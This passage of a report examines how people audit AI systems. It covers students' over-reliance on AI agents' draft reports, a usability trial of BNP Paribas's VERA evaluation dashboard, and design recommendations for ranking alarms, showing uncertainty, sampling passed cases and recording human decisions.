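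The reports are clearer evidence. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafts without changing a word. The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, so a manager would have received more detail but less of the auditor's own thinking. One student wrote about working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The over-reliance appeared in a 12-minute session, and the experiment did not measure lasting loss of skill. If anything, students may have learned something. Messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available and 4.4% when they were not, and some students said the suggestions had taught them new tactics. Others felt that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The 12.9% figure has the same weakness as the main result, because an agent had commented on the answers.

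To find out whether auditors lose skill when they work with agents, researchers would have to let one group use agents for several months while another worked without them, then give both the same audit to do unaided. Nobody appears to have done this with auditors of AI systems. Skill loss is still plausible, because people who only approve finished drafts get little practice at finding faults.

### What VERA shows a reviewer

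At BNP Paribas, the people who approve an AI system are usually not the engineers who test it. Engineers used to bring a summary slide to the review meeting. In one review, someone asked which tests had produced the system's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant responses.

Quériaux and colleagues built the VERA dashboard to make such questions easier to answer. A reviewer first sees the overall score, the number of requirements in each band and the weakest requirements. A table below lists failed requirements first, followed by degraded, untested and healthy ones. Opening a row shows the benchmarks behind the score, each benchmark's result and one of the model's responses. A panel beside it identifies the exact test run and version of the code. Security, data science and responsible AI staff each have their own view.

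The researchers tested the dashboard on ten people. Each answered six factual questions about a completed evaluation from the raw files, then six similar questions using VERA. Correct answers rose from 27 of 60 to 42 of 60, a statistically significant difference. The median time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

| Task | Correct from raw files | Correct with VERA |
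|---|---|---|
| Count the requirements in each band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Read a score and its confidence interval | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Trace which benchmarks lie behind a result | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's raw responses | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Count the benchmarks that ran | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

VERA helped most where it had already sorted the results. It did worse than the raw files on the last task because it groups benchmarks by requirement, while an auditor who wants to know what the tests left out needs the log's list of individual benchmarks.

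The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the trial. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, and none was known to be a compliance reviewer, the kind of person VERA is for. Only five of the nine people who tried to start a new evaluation succeeded on the first attempt. The questions tested whether people could read the results, not whether they would make a better decision about releasing a model.

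### Designing alarms for the person who reads them

Of the design choices that the evidence supports, ranking alarms has the best support, because an auditor who can't read every alarm should at least read the worst ones. But people disagree about which are worst. Of the four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed, one started with the most common failures and another with the most severe. A third put privacy, fairness and breaches of policy first, however rare they were. The company should therefore write down its ranking rule and let auditors sort the list in other ways.

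Each alarm should also link to the raw evidence. For the lender, this would mean the week's applications, the logs, and the versions of the model and the check. The practitioners wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair, which requires the full conversation as well as the result. The small gain in finding raw responses with VERA suggests that a link alone isn't enough to help people find what they need.

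The screen should show uncertainty beside the result. If the lender's alarm showed the confidence interval and the number of foreign-born applicants, the auditor would see that one week's data might be misleading. The screen should also mark any check that didn't run properly. BNP Paribas added such a mark after a reviewer mistook the score from a simple substitute test for a proper measurement. Neither experiment tested whether showing uncertainty helps auditors make better decisions.

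The order in which auditors see a conversation and the software's assessment of it may also matter. Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to think about and doing part of their thinking for them. A company could show the auditor the conversation first, ask for a judgement, and only then show the software's assessment. This would take longer, so it may suit serious alarms better than routine ones.

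Auditors also need to examine some results that passed. In the example with 0.3% false positives, reviewing the alarms takes 19 of the auditor's 30 hours, leaving time to check about 44 passes. If a broken check were wrongly passing 5% of cases, a random sample of 44 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of these errors. But if the only errors are the 5 missed violations among some 9,925 passes, the chance is about 2%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a check has stopped working, but it is unlikely to find rare misses. Judging the cases without seeing the software's result would also give auditors regular practice, which might help them keep their skills.

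Every alarm needs a named person who decides what to do about it and records why. A name alone doesn't prove that the person thought about the case, so the record should also include the software's draft and the person's changes to it.
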